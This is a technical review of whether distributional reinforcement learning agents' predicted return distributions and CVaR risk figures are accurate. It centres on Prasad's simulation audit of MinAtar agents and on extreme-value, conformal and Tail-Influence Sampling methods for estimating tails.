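Théate and Ernst proposed return distributions as a way for people to understand a system's decisions. They inspected plots of the distributions their own system learned and judged them accurate "qualitatively from a human perspective". They trained the system in three grid worlds of nine squares each. For each world, they plotted the distributions for one state, chosen because the next move would commit the system to a safe or a risky route.

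The risks in these worlds were large and easy to see. In the one described in the first section, the risky goal gives a reward of either about 1 or about −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two peaks lie 20 standard deviations apart. The learned distribution has both peaks, but it is hard to judge by eye how much probability each one holds. The system's own risk measure, the 10% VaR, is no stricter a test of those probabilities, because it falls in the lower peak whether the network gives that peak a probability of 15% or 40%.

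Théate and Ernst chose their algorithm because it had done well in an earlier comparison. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021), Théate, Wehenkel and colleagues worked out the best policy for a larger grid world by hand and simulated its returns. They plotted the simulated returns alongside the distributions that several algorithms had learned for one state. C51 and two of the three versions of the new algorithm learned distributions close to the simulated one. QR-DQN, IQN and a related quantile method did not, although their agents had also found an optimal policy. The researchers advise against using such methods for risk-aware policies.

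Théate, Wehenkel and colleagues attribute the failure to a step that averages the quantiles of the possible next states. Suppose a state leads with probability 1% to a next state whose return is always −89, and otherwise to one whose return is always 11, as under Policy B. The average is 0.01 × (−89) + 0.99 × 11 = 10 at every quantile, so Policy B looks the same as Policy A. This explains why the third version of their own algorithm failed. QR-DQN and IQN avoid this averaging because they compare every predicted quantile with every target, so their poor plots probably have other causes.

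### What Prasad's audit tested

Judging one state by eye gives weak evidence either way. Prasad's audit, whose main result appears in the first section, used simulations and formal tests on 1,617 states from 33 agents. Its first version, *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Prasad, 2026), describes the method in full.

The audit concerns trade-offs between two actions. If one action has the better return at every quantile, anyone who prefers higher returns should take it, however cautious they are. Risk only matters to the choice when each action is better at some quantiles. To find such cases, Prasad subtracts the difference in means from the Wasserstein distance of the previous section:

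$$\Delta = W_1(Z_1, Z_2) - \big|\mathbb{E}[Z_1] - \mathbb{E}[Z_2]\big|$$

Policy B returns 1 more than Policy A's steady 10 in 99% of cases and 99 less in the other 1%, so the distance between them is 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98. Their means are equal, so the excess gap $\Delta$ is also 1.98. For a policy that returns 10 or 12 with equal probability, the distance from Policy A and the difference in means are both 1, so the excess gap is zero. This policy is more variable than Policy A but never returns less.

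The agents used QR-DQN (15 agents), C51 (nine) and IQN (nine). They played Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games on a 10 × 10 grid. For each agent, the audit had four steps:

1. Let the trained agent play until it has visited 2,000 different states. Rank them by the predicted excess gap between the two actions with the highest predicted means.
2. Pick 49 states from across the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%.
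3. For each of the two actions, restart the game 2,000 times from saved copies of the state, take the action, and let the agent carry on with its usual policy.
4. Compute the excess gap from the simulated returns and compare it with the prediction.

Prasad used the bootstrap to estimate which values the simulations could plausibly support, and counted a prediction as refuted if it was larger than nearly all of them. A trade-off counted as confirmed if the simulated excess gap was larger than chance alone would produce, which Prasad estimated from the gap between two halves of the same action's rollouts. Hundreds of tests will produce some false findings, so Prasad also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 10%.

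### Most of the strongest predictions were false

The table gives the share of predicted trade-offs in the top 2% of each ranking that the simulations refuted.

| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

After the correction, the simulations confirmed no trade-offs in any of the 1,617 states. The correlation between predicted and simulated excess gaps was between −0.11 and 0.08 for every combination of algorithm and game.

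The clearest failures came from Breakout states in which the ball was already lost. All 2,000 simulated futures gave the same return, yet the network predicted wide distributions for both actions, with an excess gap of up to 0.44. Such states made up a fifth of the top-ranked Breakout states for QR-DQN. An overseer would have seen a difficult choice between two risky actions, even though the result was already settled.

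Hidden information, which widened the predicted distributions in Pong, is an obvious suspect. Prasad therefore looked separately at states where the screen nearly determines the distribution of outcomes. For QR-DQN, the refutation rate among the top-ranked ones was 80% in Breakout and 91% in Asterix. (Seaquest had only one such state.)

Across the 33 agents, the final score had almost no correlation with the refutation rate. In Breakout, QR-DQN's refutation rate was 81% after 500,000 training steps and 83% after 3 million, while the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. The false trade-offs also differed from one training run to the next. When Prasad ran four other agents, trained in the same way, on the same state, they typically reproduced about 4% of a top-ranked gap.

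The three algorithms represent distributions in different ways, so Prasad suspects the trouble comes from bootstrapping from a policy that is still changing, which all three do. The previous section gave theoretical reasons to expect this.

### Why the most alarming states are the least reliable

Ranking states by predicted risk also brings the largest errors to the top, where an overseer with limited time would look first. Suppose the actions within each state have no real difference, so every predicted difference is error, with a standard deviation of 1. The ten highest predictions among 2,000 states would still all be around 2.6 or more. If real differences varied as much as the errors, and both followed bell curves, about half of each large prediction would be real on average.

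The audit fits this pattern. For QR-DQN in Breakout and Seaquest, the simulations refuted about 94% of the predictions in the top 0.5% of the ranking and almost none in the lower three quarters. Most of those lower-ranked predictions were too small to exceed the simulation noise, so the simulations couldn't have refuted them even if they were wrong.

To separate the two effects, Prasad shuffled each QR-DQN agent's predictions among its audited states. This kept the predictions' sizes and ranking but removed any link to the true outcomes. On average, the simulations refuted 81% of the shuffled top predictions and 79% of the real ones, so the networks assigned their strongest warnings to states about as well as chance would have.

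Developers who validate a display on a random sample of states may conclude that it works, because most of the predictions they check will be too small to refute. The overseer will mostly see predictions large enough to trigger an alarm, so a fair check has to include the states that produce them.

### A game with known risks

To check whether the test was too strict to confirm anything, Prasad built a control, a ten-step corridor in which the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 at each step or gamble. A gamble of size $g$ pays 0.5 + $g$ or 0.5 − $g$ with equal probability, so both choices have the same mean. The agent can see every gamble's size, which ranges from 0 to 2.

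Here the same audit confirmed 143 of 147 trade-offs, and the four exceptions were states with no gamble. The correlation between predicted and simulated gaps was 0.92. When the two actions had clearly different CVaRs, ranking them by the network's CVaR identified the safer one at least 99% of the time.

In a fainter version, with gambles between 0.05 and 0.4, the audit still confirmed 96 to 100% of the real trade-offs at each size. QR-DQN can therefore learn real risks, and the audit can detect them. But the predictions in the faint version were much too small:

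| Size of gamble | Simulated excess gap | Predicted excess gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.082 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 0.148 | 0.060 |
| 0.4 | 0.350 | 0.165 |

The network ranked the gambles well but understated the trade-offs by a factor of two to nearly five. The ranking is good enough for choosing between actions, but the understated figures would mislead an overseer who compares them with a fixed safety limit, even in a game where the audit went well.

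### What happens when someone follows the advice

Prasad also tested whether the predicted CVaR would have helped someone choose between two actions, using the top-ranked states in which the actions' simulated 10% CVaRs clearly differed. The test compared picking the action with the better predicted CVaR to picking the one with the better predicted mean. The table shows how often each method picked the action that was safer in the simulations.

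| Algorithm | Game | Predicted CVaR | Predicted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Breakout | 81% | 44% |
| QR-DQN | Seaquest | 34% | 63% |
| QR-DQN | Asterix | 52% | 48% |
| C51 | Breakout | 65% | 71% |
| C51 | Seaquest | 28% | 56% |
| C51 | Asterix | 36% | 57% |
| IQN | Breakout | 79% | 42% |
| IQN | Seaquest | 51% | 49% |
| IQN | Asterix | 47% | 73% |

In Breakout, following QR-DQN's CVaR gave a result 0.20 worse than the best available CVaR on average, while following the mean gave a result 1.36 worse. In Seaquest the shortfall was 0.65 with CVaR and 0.30 with the mean, so an overseer would have done better to ignore the risk figure. Prasad found nothing that would let a user tell in advance whether CVaR or the mean would work better in a given game.

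These percentages come from few states. QR-DQN's 34% in Seaquest is 12 correct choices out of 35, and chance alone would produce a result at least that bad about one time in 22. The evidence is much stronger at the 25% tail level, where chance would produce a result at least as bad as the observed one less than one time in 1,000.

The actions' CVaRs differed even though the audit found no trade-offs, probably because one action was better in both its mean and its tail. If so, an accurate mean would have picked the safer action every time. In Breakout the learned mean picked it only 44% of the time, which suggests that the learned means were wrong too, at least in these states. Part of the CVaR's success there may therefore come from being compared with inaccurate means.

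### Attempted repairs

Prasad tried three repairs that other researchers might have expected to work.

Training the agent to maximise its own 25% CVaR did not help. The refutation rate in the top 2% was between 88% and 98%, and there were again no confirmations in simulation. Although these agents were trained to be cautious, they had not learned where the dangers were.

Averaging five networks gave a lower refutation rate than using a single network from the same group. The rate fell from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. The simulations confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout, the only confirmed ones in any of the MinAtar experiments. One might have expected averaging to remove more of the false trade-offs, since they differ so much between training runs.

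The third repair was recalibration. Prasad used some of the audited states to learn a rule that estimates simulated gaps from predicted ones and never reverses the order of two predictions. On the remaining states from the corridor games, the rule corrected the underestimated gaps and kept 98 to 99% of the real trade-offs. On MinAtar, it shrank the largest predictions to between 12% and 22% of their size and kept none. Prasad concludes that the MinAtar networks contain no usable information about trade-offs, which would be worse than having the wrong scale.

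That conclusion goes a little too far. If a game contains almost no trade-offs, shrinking every prediction towards zero is the right correction, and no network could have passed by keeping the real trade-offs. The result confirms the audit's finding that the predictions were false, but it can't show what the same networks would have learned in a game with more trade-offs.

After fine-tuning on simulated returns, the network's average distance from those returns in states it had not seen during fine-tuning fell from 2.13 to 1.12 (Wasserstein distance), so the network can represent more accurate distributions. But the share of refuted trade-offs rose from 25% to 33%. A trade-off is a small difference between two large quantities, so it can stay wrong even when the estimates of both improve.

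Prasad also looked for a warning sign that would work without simulations. A detector using 13 features of the predicted distributions, such as their spread and skew, was no better at spotting refuted predictions than the size of the predicted gap alone. None of these experiments froze the policy and learned its distributions afresh, the remedy suggested in the previous section.

### Two mistakes in earlier versions of the audit

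The published design was Prasad's third. The first two gave convincing but wrong results, and anyone who checks a risk display against a simulator could make the same mistakes.

In the first version, each restart copied the game's random number generator along with the rest of the state, so all the rollouts replayed the same future and every predicted risk looked false. Prasad noticed because enemies that should have appeared at random appeared the same way each time. Giving each copy a new random seed fixes this.

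The second version used 200 rollouts per action and counted any excess gap above 0.05 as real. Two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so their excess gap is nearly always above zero. In one Breakout state with highly variable returns, the gap between two samples of 200 averaged about 0.07 and exceeded 0.22 one time in 20. As a result, the audit counted two thirds of the predictions as confirmed. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so ten times as many rollouts cut it to about a third. The final version also estimates the error separately for each state.

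One mistake made the agents look worse than they were and the other made them look better, so a surprising result in either direction is a reason to check the simulator. Training and auditing all the MinAtar and corridor agents, with millions of rollouts, cost less than $9 in computing time. The main obstacle is that few operators of physical systems have a simulator that can restart from any state.

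### How far the result reaches

The audit measured relative risk. If a network wrongly gave both actions a 5% chance of losing 100, the excess gap could still be zero, but an overseer deciding whether to stop the system would be badly misinformed. The fine-tuning experiment gives a hint about absolute accuracy. Before fine-tuning, the learned distributions differed from the simulated ones by about 2.1 on average, more than ten times the size of a typical top-ranked trade-off in Breakout. That distance doesn't distinguish errors in the mean from errors in the tail, but it gives no reason to trust the absolute figures more than the relative ones.

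The lack of real trade-offs is a more serious limit, and Prasad calls it the most important alternative explanation. When the true gaps are all close to zero, one would expect a correlation near zero and no confirmations. The refutations don't have this weakness, because a refuted prediction of a large trade-off is wrong whether or not trade-offs exist elsewhere. The audit is therefore strong evidence about false alarms, but it contains almost no evidence about missed dangers, which an overseer would presumably fear more.

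The games also had no catastrophes that the learned distributions could have missed. C51's grid of possible returns ran from 0 to 40, so the worst outcome was to score no more points. The excess gap is not very sensitive to rare disasters. For example, an action might nearly always return 0.1 but lose about 100 once in 1,000 runs. Compared with a certain return of 0, its excess gap is only 0.2, and 2,000 rollouts have a 14% chance of containing no disaster.

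The corridor experiment shows that the networks can learn risk under favourable conditions, with the size of each gamble visible on the screen and its outcome immediate. Most risks that worry an overseer develop over many steps, like the delivery robot's crash into an obstacle it has not yet reached. Delaying each gamble's outcome by ten steps would directly test whether the networks can learn such risks, because they would have to propagate the risk to earlier states through bootstrapping.

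Full-sized Atari games provide some evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. Prasad audited two QR-DQN agents from a public collection. For the Breakout agent, simulations refuted all 14 of the top predictions. The predicted gap averaged 0.184, while the simulated gap was zero. For the Seaquest agent, simulations refuted only two of 14, because nearly all its predictions were too small to test. Both agents had trained on versions of the games without added randomness, so their predicted spread couldn't have come from chance events in the game. Prasad tried to train new agents with added randomness, but they played too badly to be worth auditing.

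### Comparisons on robot tasks

No independent team seems to have repeated the audit. Other researchers have compared learned distributions with simulated returns on robot tasks, mostly to promote a new method, and their results disagree.

*Value Flows* (2025) introduces a method that learns to turn random noise into samples of the return. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to close a window and a drawer, using buttons to unlock them. The Wasserstein distance between the new method's distribution and the simulated returns was a third of the best alternative's. C51 produced a noisy distribution with several false peaks, and CODAC, a quantile method for learning from recorded data, produced one that had collapsed to a single peak.

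In *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026) point out a flaw in this kind of comparison. Each method had learned the returns of its own policy, but the simulated returns came from a different policy. For example, a delivery robot might squeeze past its obstacle, with a 90% chance of a return of 0 and a 10% chance of −100, while the simulated robot turns back and always gets −20. A perfect prediction for the first robot would then be off by an average of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26. A prediction of exactly −20 would get a perfect score, despite being badly wrong for that robot.

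Groom and colleagues therefore froze one policy, trained every method on it, and compared the predictions with rollouts of the same policy for 1,578 state-action pairs on the same task. This reversed the ranking. The typical error was 12.2 for C51, 16.4 for CODAC, 16.7 for IQN, 18.6 for their own method and 54.2 for Value Flows. Their method did worse than the three older ones, so they probably didn't choose the test to favor it.

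The results are another example of more accurate predictions not leading to better performance. In the *Value Flows* experiments on this family of tasks, C51 agents succeeded 4% of the time and Value Flows agents 59%. The method with the most accurate predictions can still produce the worst agent, because success also depends on how each method turns its predictions into actions.

Even C51's lead does not guarantee an accurate tail estimate. Groom and colleagues used a version of the Wasserstein distance that takes the root mean square of the gaps between quantiles. With a distance of 12.2, the 5% CVaR could be off by as much as 12.2 / √0.05, or about 55. The robot tasks are also deterministic, so returns vary only because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. Groom and colleagues say that with random transitions, their own method would average the quantiles of the next states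 and understate the spread, which is the same error that makes Policy B look like Policy A.

Two other comparisons found distributions that were too narrow, the opposite of the false spread in Prasad's games. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) used a simple chain of states in which one training objective could make the whole distribution collapse while its mean stayed about right. The easy check from the previous section, comparing the predicted mean with an ordinary learner's, would not detect this.

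*Value Forcing* (November 2026) reports that variants of C51 and IQN produced shifted or overly concentrated distributions, and that Value Flows overestimated returns on two harder tasks. In the plots, the paper's own method follows the true distributions more closely. But the plots for those two tasks start at the 5th percentile of the true returns and are extended only where needed to fit the Value Flows predictions, so they may omit most of the tail that a 5% CVaR describes.

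## Simulator experiments: methods for improving tail estimates

In Prasad's audit, averaging several networks and recalibrating their output did little to improve the tail estimates in the games. Other researchers add something the networks' training lacked. Extreme value methods add an assumption about the shape of the tail, and conformal prediction adds results held out from training. Tail-Influence Sampling collects new simulator data where it matters most, instead of relying on the network's prediction.

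### Extrapolating from moderately bad runs

An estimate of the 0.2% CVaR from 2,000 runs rests on just four of them. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics often used for floods and market crashes, tries to learn from the other bad runs as well. It relies on a theorem from the 1970s: for most common distributions, losses beyond a high enough threshold $u$ nearly follow a single family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. For a loss $L$,

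$$P(L - u > y \mid L > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ measures how far losses typically run past the threshold, and the shape $\xi$ measures how slowly the tail thins out. A negative shape means that losses have a maximum. At zero the tail is exponential, and at 1 or above the average loss is infinite. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, use the resulting formula for the CVaR loss, which for a shape other than zero is

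$$\rho_\alpha(L) \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1 + \frac{s^{\xi} - 1}{\xi}\right), \qquad s = \frac{P(L > u)}{\alpha}$$

Suppose 200 of the 2,000 runs lose more than 20, and a fit to those 200 gives a scale of 10 and a shape of 0.4. For the 0.2% tail, $s$ is 0.1 / 0.002 = 50, and the formula gives a CVaR loss of 194. This estimate uses 200 runs, whereas the simple average used four.

It is also very sensitive to the shape. With the same average excess over the threshold, a shape of 0.2 would give 136 and a shape of 0.6 would give 299. One common way to fit the curve is to match the mean $\bar Y$ and variance $S^2$ of the excesses, which gives

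$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\bar Y^2}{S^2}\right)$$

This shape estimate is always below ½. If the true shape were 0.8, the CVaR loss in the example would be 492, but a fit with the right average excess could not give more than 239. An overseer would see less than half the true figure, and more data would not correct the error.

The Pareto curve may not describe the losses above a low threshold well. Raising the threshold makes the approximation more accurate but leaves fewer runs to fit. Davar and colleagues automate the choice by trying 20 thresholds, from the 79th to the 98th percentile of the losses. With 2,000 runs, that leaves between 420 and 40 to fit. The procedure picks the lowest threshold that passes a goodness-of-fit test along with every higher one, and uses the simple average if none passes. Passing is weak evidence of a good fit, because a test on 40 runs will miss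 many bad fits.

For a safety overseer, the larger problem is that disasters may not follow the same distribution as smaller losses. Suppose a delivery robot loses more than 20 through delays on 10% of trips, and these losses have an exponential tail that exceeds 20 by 10 on average. One trip in 1,000 also ends in a collision that costs 1,000. If a sample of 2,000 trips includes no collisions, a tail fitted to the delay losses puts the 0.1% CVaR loss at about 76 instead of the true 1,000, because delays provide no information about collisions. Extrapolation is better suited to market losses, since the same price movements produce both moderate and extreme losses, and much of the evidence for these methods comes from finance.

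### Did the experiments measure the tail or the behaviour?

Most papers on extreme value methods report that a system trained to be cautious suffered less harm. This doesn't show that its tail estimate was right, for the reasons given earlier about high scores.

Davar and colleagues first checked the estimate on losses drawn from a Pareto distribution, so that the assumed shape was exactly right. They estimated the 0.2% CVaR from 2,000 losses at a time. Extrapolation generally had the smaller error, but the advantage was large only for the heaviest tail, with a shape parameter of 0.8. They then tested the estimate on hedging, in which a bank that has sold an option trades to offset its possible losses. A million simulated price paths gave a reference value of 40.37 for the 0.1% CVaR loss under the best policy. Extrapolation was much more accurate with 1,000 paths per estimate, where the simple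 average depends on the single worst path, but the gap narrowed with 10,000 paths.

These are the most direct results in favour of extrapolation. However, the error figure compares the estimated CVaR of the current policy with the true CVaR of the best policy, so it combines estimation error with the policy's shortcomings. Neither method settled on the best policy.

The method of Davar and colleagues could adjust only a few policy settings at a time. Pérez Mendoza and Godin extended it to neural networks in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (October 2026). They trained two otherwise identical hedging networks to minimise the 0.1% CVaR loss, one using the simple average and the other using the Pareto formula. The simulated stock occasionally jumped upwards, which is when the seller of this option loses most. They tested both networks on 100,000 ordinary price paths and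 on 3,000 paths selected from the 0.1% that were most expensive for an unhedged seller.

| Hedging loss | Ordinary paths, simple average | Ordinary paths, Pareto | Extreme paths, simple average | Extreme paths, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The two methods behaved differently on the extreme paths, and the difference persisted when the researchers cut the training data from 400,000 paths to 50,000. But they warn that this doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the 0.1% CVaR on validation data was roughly the same for both methods after about 20 passes through the training data. The researchers also didn't compare the Pareto formula's CVaR with a brute-force value in the hedging task, so the experiment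 doesn't show whether an overseer should believe the formula's estimate.

In another test, where the best policy was known, both methods came close to it. That policy minimises the CVaR at every tail level, so a method could have come close to it even with a badly wrong estimate of the 1% tail.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a Pareto fit to add a safety margin for simulated robots. The robots collect costs for unsafe behaviour, such as breaking a speed limit, and the usual rule is that the average total cost must stay below 25. Extreme Value Policy Optimization instead requires the average plus an extreme quantile of the fitted excess to stay below 25. In the navigation tasks, robots trained this way soon met the limit and stayed within it for the rest of training, while a well-known method that constrains only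 the average exceeded it in one task. The new method met the limit in one task with a Pareto fit based on as few as 10 samples.

This is good evidence for the margin but weak evidence for the tail estimate. The paper's only check on the tail compares how well the Pareto curve and a bell curve fit the training data. The Pareto curve fits better on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Leaving out a disaster with a probability of 1% changes that statistic by at most 0.01, so it is barely sensitive to the tail. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit may be poor when extreme costs are not clearly separate from normal ones.

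Two choices in the method also make its tail estimate hard to trust. It sets the threshold at the average cost, although the theorem concerns high thresholds. It also reuses runs from older policies to get more data, multiplying each run's cost by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's. With a ratio of 0.5, a cost of 100 becomes a cost of 50. This gives the same average as counting the run half as much, but not the same tail, because the run should keep its cost of 100 and get half the weight.

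### Fitting the curve to the network's own predictions

Two older methods use the Pareto curve inside a distributional agent. One, from *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023), fits the curve to samples from the worst 4% of the network's predicted distribution, then uses it to build the targets for the next update. This may make the tail estimate less noisy, but the samples are the network's own predictions, so the curve will miss any danger missing from them.

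Somavaji NS and colleagues compared the predicted returns with rollouts from one starting state in each of three simulated robot tasks. The Wasserstein distance between the two was 14.9 for their method and 37.6 for the best alternative in the first task, 0.6 and 28.8 in the second, and 3.3 and 22.0 in the third.

These large gaps may partly reflect returns that were easier to predict, because each agent was predicting the returns of its own policy. In the first task, a robot that ran too fast had a 5% chance of a penalty at each step. The new agent was over the speed limit 3% of the time, and the others between 17% and 41% of the time. An agent that rarely risks the penalty has steadier returns, which are easier to predict. In the second task, the new agent's predicted and simulated returns were both around 129 to 130. Testing every method on a single frozen policy, as in Groom and colleagues'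 comparison, would have separated better prediction from returns that were easier to predict.

Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues (2024), in *EX-DRL*, fit a Pareto tail to the lowest 5% of a hedging agent's learned quantiles. They conclude that it predicts extreme quantiles more precisely, but they report the agents' profit and loss rather than the accuracy of those predictions. At high volatility, for agents trained on the 1% CVaR, the 1% VaR of the profit was −13.0 with the Pareto tail and −14.6 without it, so the agent with the Pareto tail lost less in bad scenarios. These results don't show whether that agent had predicted −13.0, which Malekzadeh and colleagues could have checked with the same 5,000 test scenarios.

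### Adjusting intervals with held-out results

Conformal prediction assumes nothing about the shape of the tail. It measures how wrong a model was on data kept out of training and widens the model's predictions to match. Applying it to returns is difficult, because successive states in a run resemble each other and a return with no final step is never fully observed. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, deal with both problems as follows:

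1. Split the recorded data in two and train a distributional model on one part.
2. For each state in the other part, add up the next $k$ observed rewards. Fill in the rest of the return with a random draw from the model's prediction for the state reached by then.
3. Record how far this partly observed return lies from the model's predicted mean.
4. Draw a random sample of these errors, favouring states like those the system will meet in use, and find the size that roughly 90% of them do not exceed. The interval for a new state is its predicted mean plus or minus that size.
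5. Repeat the sampling 50 times and keep the values that enough of the intervals contain.

If the model predicts a mean return of 10 and 90% of the sampled errors are 7 or less, one such interval runs from 3 to 17.

For data from the same policy, Gan and colleagues prove that with enough held-out data, a nominal 90% interval contains the true return with a probability of at least

$$0.9 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{|\hat w - w|} - \sqrt{2\,D\,\gamma^k\,\overline{W}_1}$$

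The first deduction is half the average error in the weights used in step 4. In the second, $D$ is the highest density of any return distribution and $\overline{W}_1$ is the model's expected Wasserstein error in its worst state. Using more observed rewards shrinks the second deduction, because the model then supplies less of the return.

The guarantee can be loose. With perfect weights, a discount factor of 0.8, a density of at most 0.2 and a Wasserstein error of 0.5, the guaranteed coverage is 50% with one observed reward, 64% with five and 85% with 20. If the discount factor is 0.99 instead, reaching 85% takes about 444 observed rewards. The theorem also requires a smooth return distribution, so it doesn't apply to Policy B, which has only two possible returns.

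In simulations, the intervals did much better than the bound requires. Gan and colleagues tested a task with two states and one with continuous states, each with a discount factor of 0.8 and between one and five observed rewards. The adjusted intervals contained close to 90% of the returns, both for the policy that produced the data and for a slightly different one. The intervals from the model's raw quantiles contained too few. In the two-state task the model had 20 quantiles, and by the paper's formula the raw interval ran from the lowest (2.5%) to the highest (97.5%). Accurate quantiles would have covered 95% of the returns, so covering less than 90% is a serious error for such a simple task.

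The corrected 90% figure is an average over states, so an overseer could easily read too much into it. Suppose 5% of states are dangerous, and the intervals contain the return 94% of the time in ordinary states but 14% of the time in dangerous ones. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 14% = 90%, yet in dangerous states the interval misses the return 86% of the time. The version that Gan and colleagues tested is prone to this problem because it adds the same margin to every state within each sampling round. They mention error scores that would let the width vary, which should help, but these still guarantee only average coverage.

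A 90% interval also gives little information about a 1% tail. For Policy B, an interval containing only the return of 11 is correct 99% of the time and leaves out the −89. The 10% of returns that a two-sided interval may miss can all lie below it, and the guarantee doesn't limit how far below. A one-sided limit that returns fall below at most 1% of the time would be more useful to an overseer. Standard conformal prediction needs at least 99 independent held-out returns to set such a limit, and at least 999 for a 0.1% limit. Like VaR, the limit doesn't measure how bad the returns below it are.

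Finally, the held-out returns are only partly observed. With five observed rewards and a discount factor of 0.8, the model's own prediction has a weight of 33%, and with a factor of 0.99 it has a weight of 95%. If that prediction leaves out a disaster that happens after step $k$, the calibration data will leave it out too.

### Spending test runs where they matter

Tail-Influence Sampling, which Bourigault and colleagues introduced in September 2026, estimates the CVaR of a fixed policy from new samples. The tester must be able to put the system into any state, take an action and observe what happens next. The tester must then decide how to divide a limited number of these samples among the states.

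In the delivery robot example, the road is blocked on 10% of trips, and the robot crashes on 10% of those. The 5% CVaR is −20, since the worst 5% of trips consist of the 1% that return −100 and another 4% that return 0. A tester with 1,000 samples can run about 909 whole trips, because each trip uses one sample to see whether the road is clear and a second if it is blocked. Only about 91 trips reach an obstacle, and the typical error in the CVaR estimate is 6.6. If the tester instead takes 500 samples at the depot and 500 at the obstacle, the typical error falls to 3.8, which reduces the squared error by two thirds.

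The method works out such a split without knowing the probabilities in advance:

1. Take a small pilot sample of equal size from every state and action, and build a rough model from it.
2. Use the model to compute the return distribution and its VaR.
3. For each pilot sample, calculate how far that one outcome would move the final CVaR. The spread of these effects, $\sigma_g$, is the tail influence of the state and action $g$.
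4. Divide most of the remaining samples in proportion to tail influence, and spread a small share evenly as a precaution.
5. Discard the pilot and compute the CVaR from the new samples.

With $n_g$ samples for each state and action, the squared error is approximately

$$\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}$$

Sampling in proportion to $\sigma_g$ minimizes this. In the robot's case, the depot and the obstacle have equal influence, so the even split is best. A state the system visits constantly gets few samples if its outcomes are predictable or never reach the tail.

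### What a small pilot can miss

The pilot is the weak point because it can miss rare failures. If a failure happens 1% of the time, the chance that it doesn't appear is 67% in 40 samples and 36% in 101. A state whose failure doesn't appear looks harmless, so it gets almost none of the later samples. If it ends up with a tenth of the samples it should have, its contribution to the squared error is ten times as large.

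Bourigault and colleagues built an artificial test with pilots of these sizes. When ten actions were equally important and each had a 1% chance of failure, Tail-Influence Sampling had 4.3 to 5.4 times the squared error of equal sampling. When only one action mattered, its squared error was 0.16 to 0.22 times that of equal sampling. The method is useful when the danger is concentrated in a few places that a small pilot can find.

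An "anchored" version limits the error by averaging the tail-based split with one based on how often the system visits each state. In theory, its squared error for large samples is at most twice that of the better split. In the artificial test, it reduced the worst result from 5.4 to 2.0 times the error of equal sampling, but it also improved less on equal sampling when one action mattered. It can't help with states that are both rarely visited and apparently harmless, and many serious hazards are of this kind.

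### Results on a cliff and on language models

CliffWalking is a small grid world in which a walker on slippery ground tries to reach a goal beside a cliff. Each fall subtracts 100 points and sends the walker back to the start. With the same number of simulated steps, enough for about 3,000 complete runs, Tail-Influence Sampling had a 76% lower squared error than complete rollouts. On the game's own scoring scale, the true 10% CVaR is about −813, and the typical error was about 4 with Tail-Influence Sampling and 9 with rollouts.

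However, this test involved frequent accidents rather than a rare disaster, since a CVaR of −813 means roughly eight falls per run. A version that chose its samples to estimate the mean already had 71% lower squared error than rollouts, so most of the improvement came from restarting in chosen states and reusing information from each sample, and less came from targeting the tail. Tail-Influence Sampling also beat complete rollouts in all 18 cases of a harder test, which used inventory simulations with supply disruptions as rare as 1%.

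Language models suit the method because a tester can recreate a state by writing it into a prompt. In the FinQA experiments, a model started from one of eight prepared answers to a question about a financial report and reviewed the answer several times. Each prompt contained the question, the current answer, the model's stated confidence and an instruction, but no history, so 73 prompts covered every situation. The score fell as the numerical error grew. With six calls per run, complete runs had 2.4 to 3.4 times the squared error of the anchored version. Across all the budgets tested with the model Phi-4-mini, this ratio ranged from about 1.6 to 3.4.

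With three calls per run, the anchored version beat complete runs on Phi-4-mini at the larger budgets, but complete runs did better on Qwen3-4B, which made so few errors that the pilots seldom contained one.

Targeting the tail doesn't explain the six-call result either. Bourigault and colleagues compared the anchored version with an otherwise identical one that targeted the mean. In the six-call reviews, the mean version was clearly better in nine of 12 settings and never clearly worse. This is the rare-failure case from the theory section, in which the CVaR is just a rescaled mean. Targeting the tail did help on MMLU-Pro exam questions, where failures were more common. With a score that made confident mistakes nearly worthless, the tail version was clearly better in 23 of 24 settings. Choosing between the two versions by how much their plans differed in the pilot gave the better version,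 or an equally good one, in 141 of 148 comparisons.

All the language-model tests used stored response probabilities, so they show how the method would divide a budget but not what a live test would cost. A working agent also carries a long history from step to step, so a tester could not list all its possible states in 73 prompts.

### What each approach needs

| | Pareto extrapolation | Conformal prediction | Tail-Influence Sampling |
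|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Complete runs of the policy | Recorded steps kept out of training | New samples from states the tester chooses |
| Simulator | Useful | Not needed | Needed, with restarts from any state |
| Main assumption | Disasters continue the curve of smaller losses | Reweighted old states resemble the new ones | A short list of states captures everything relevant |
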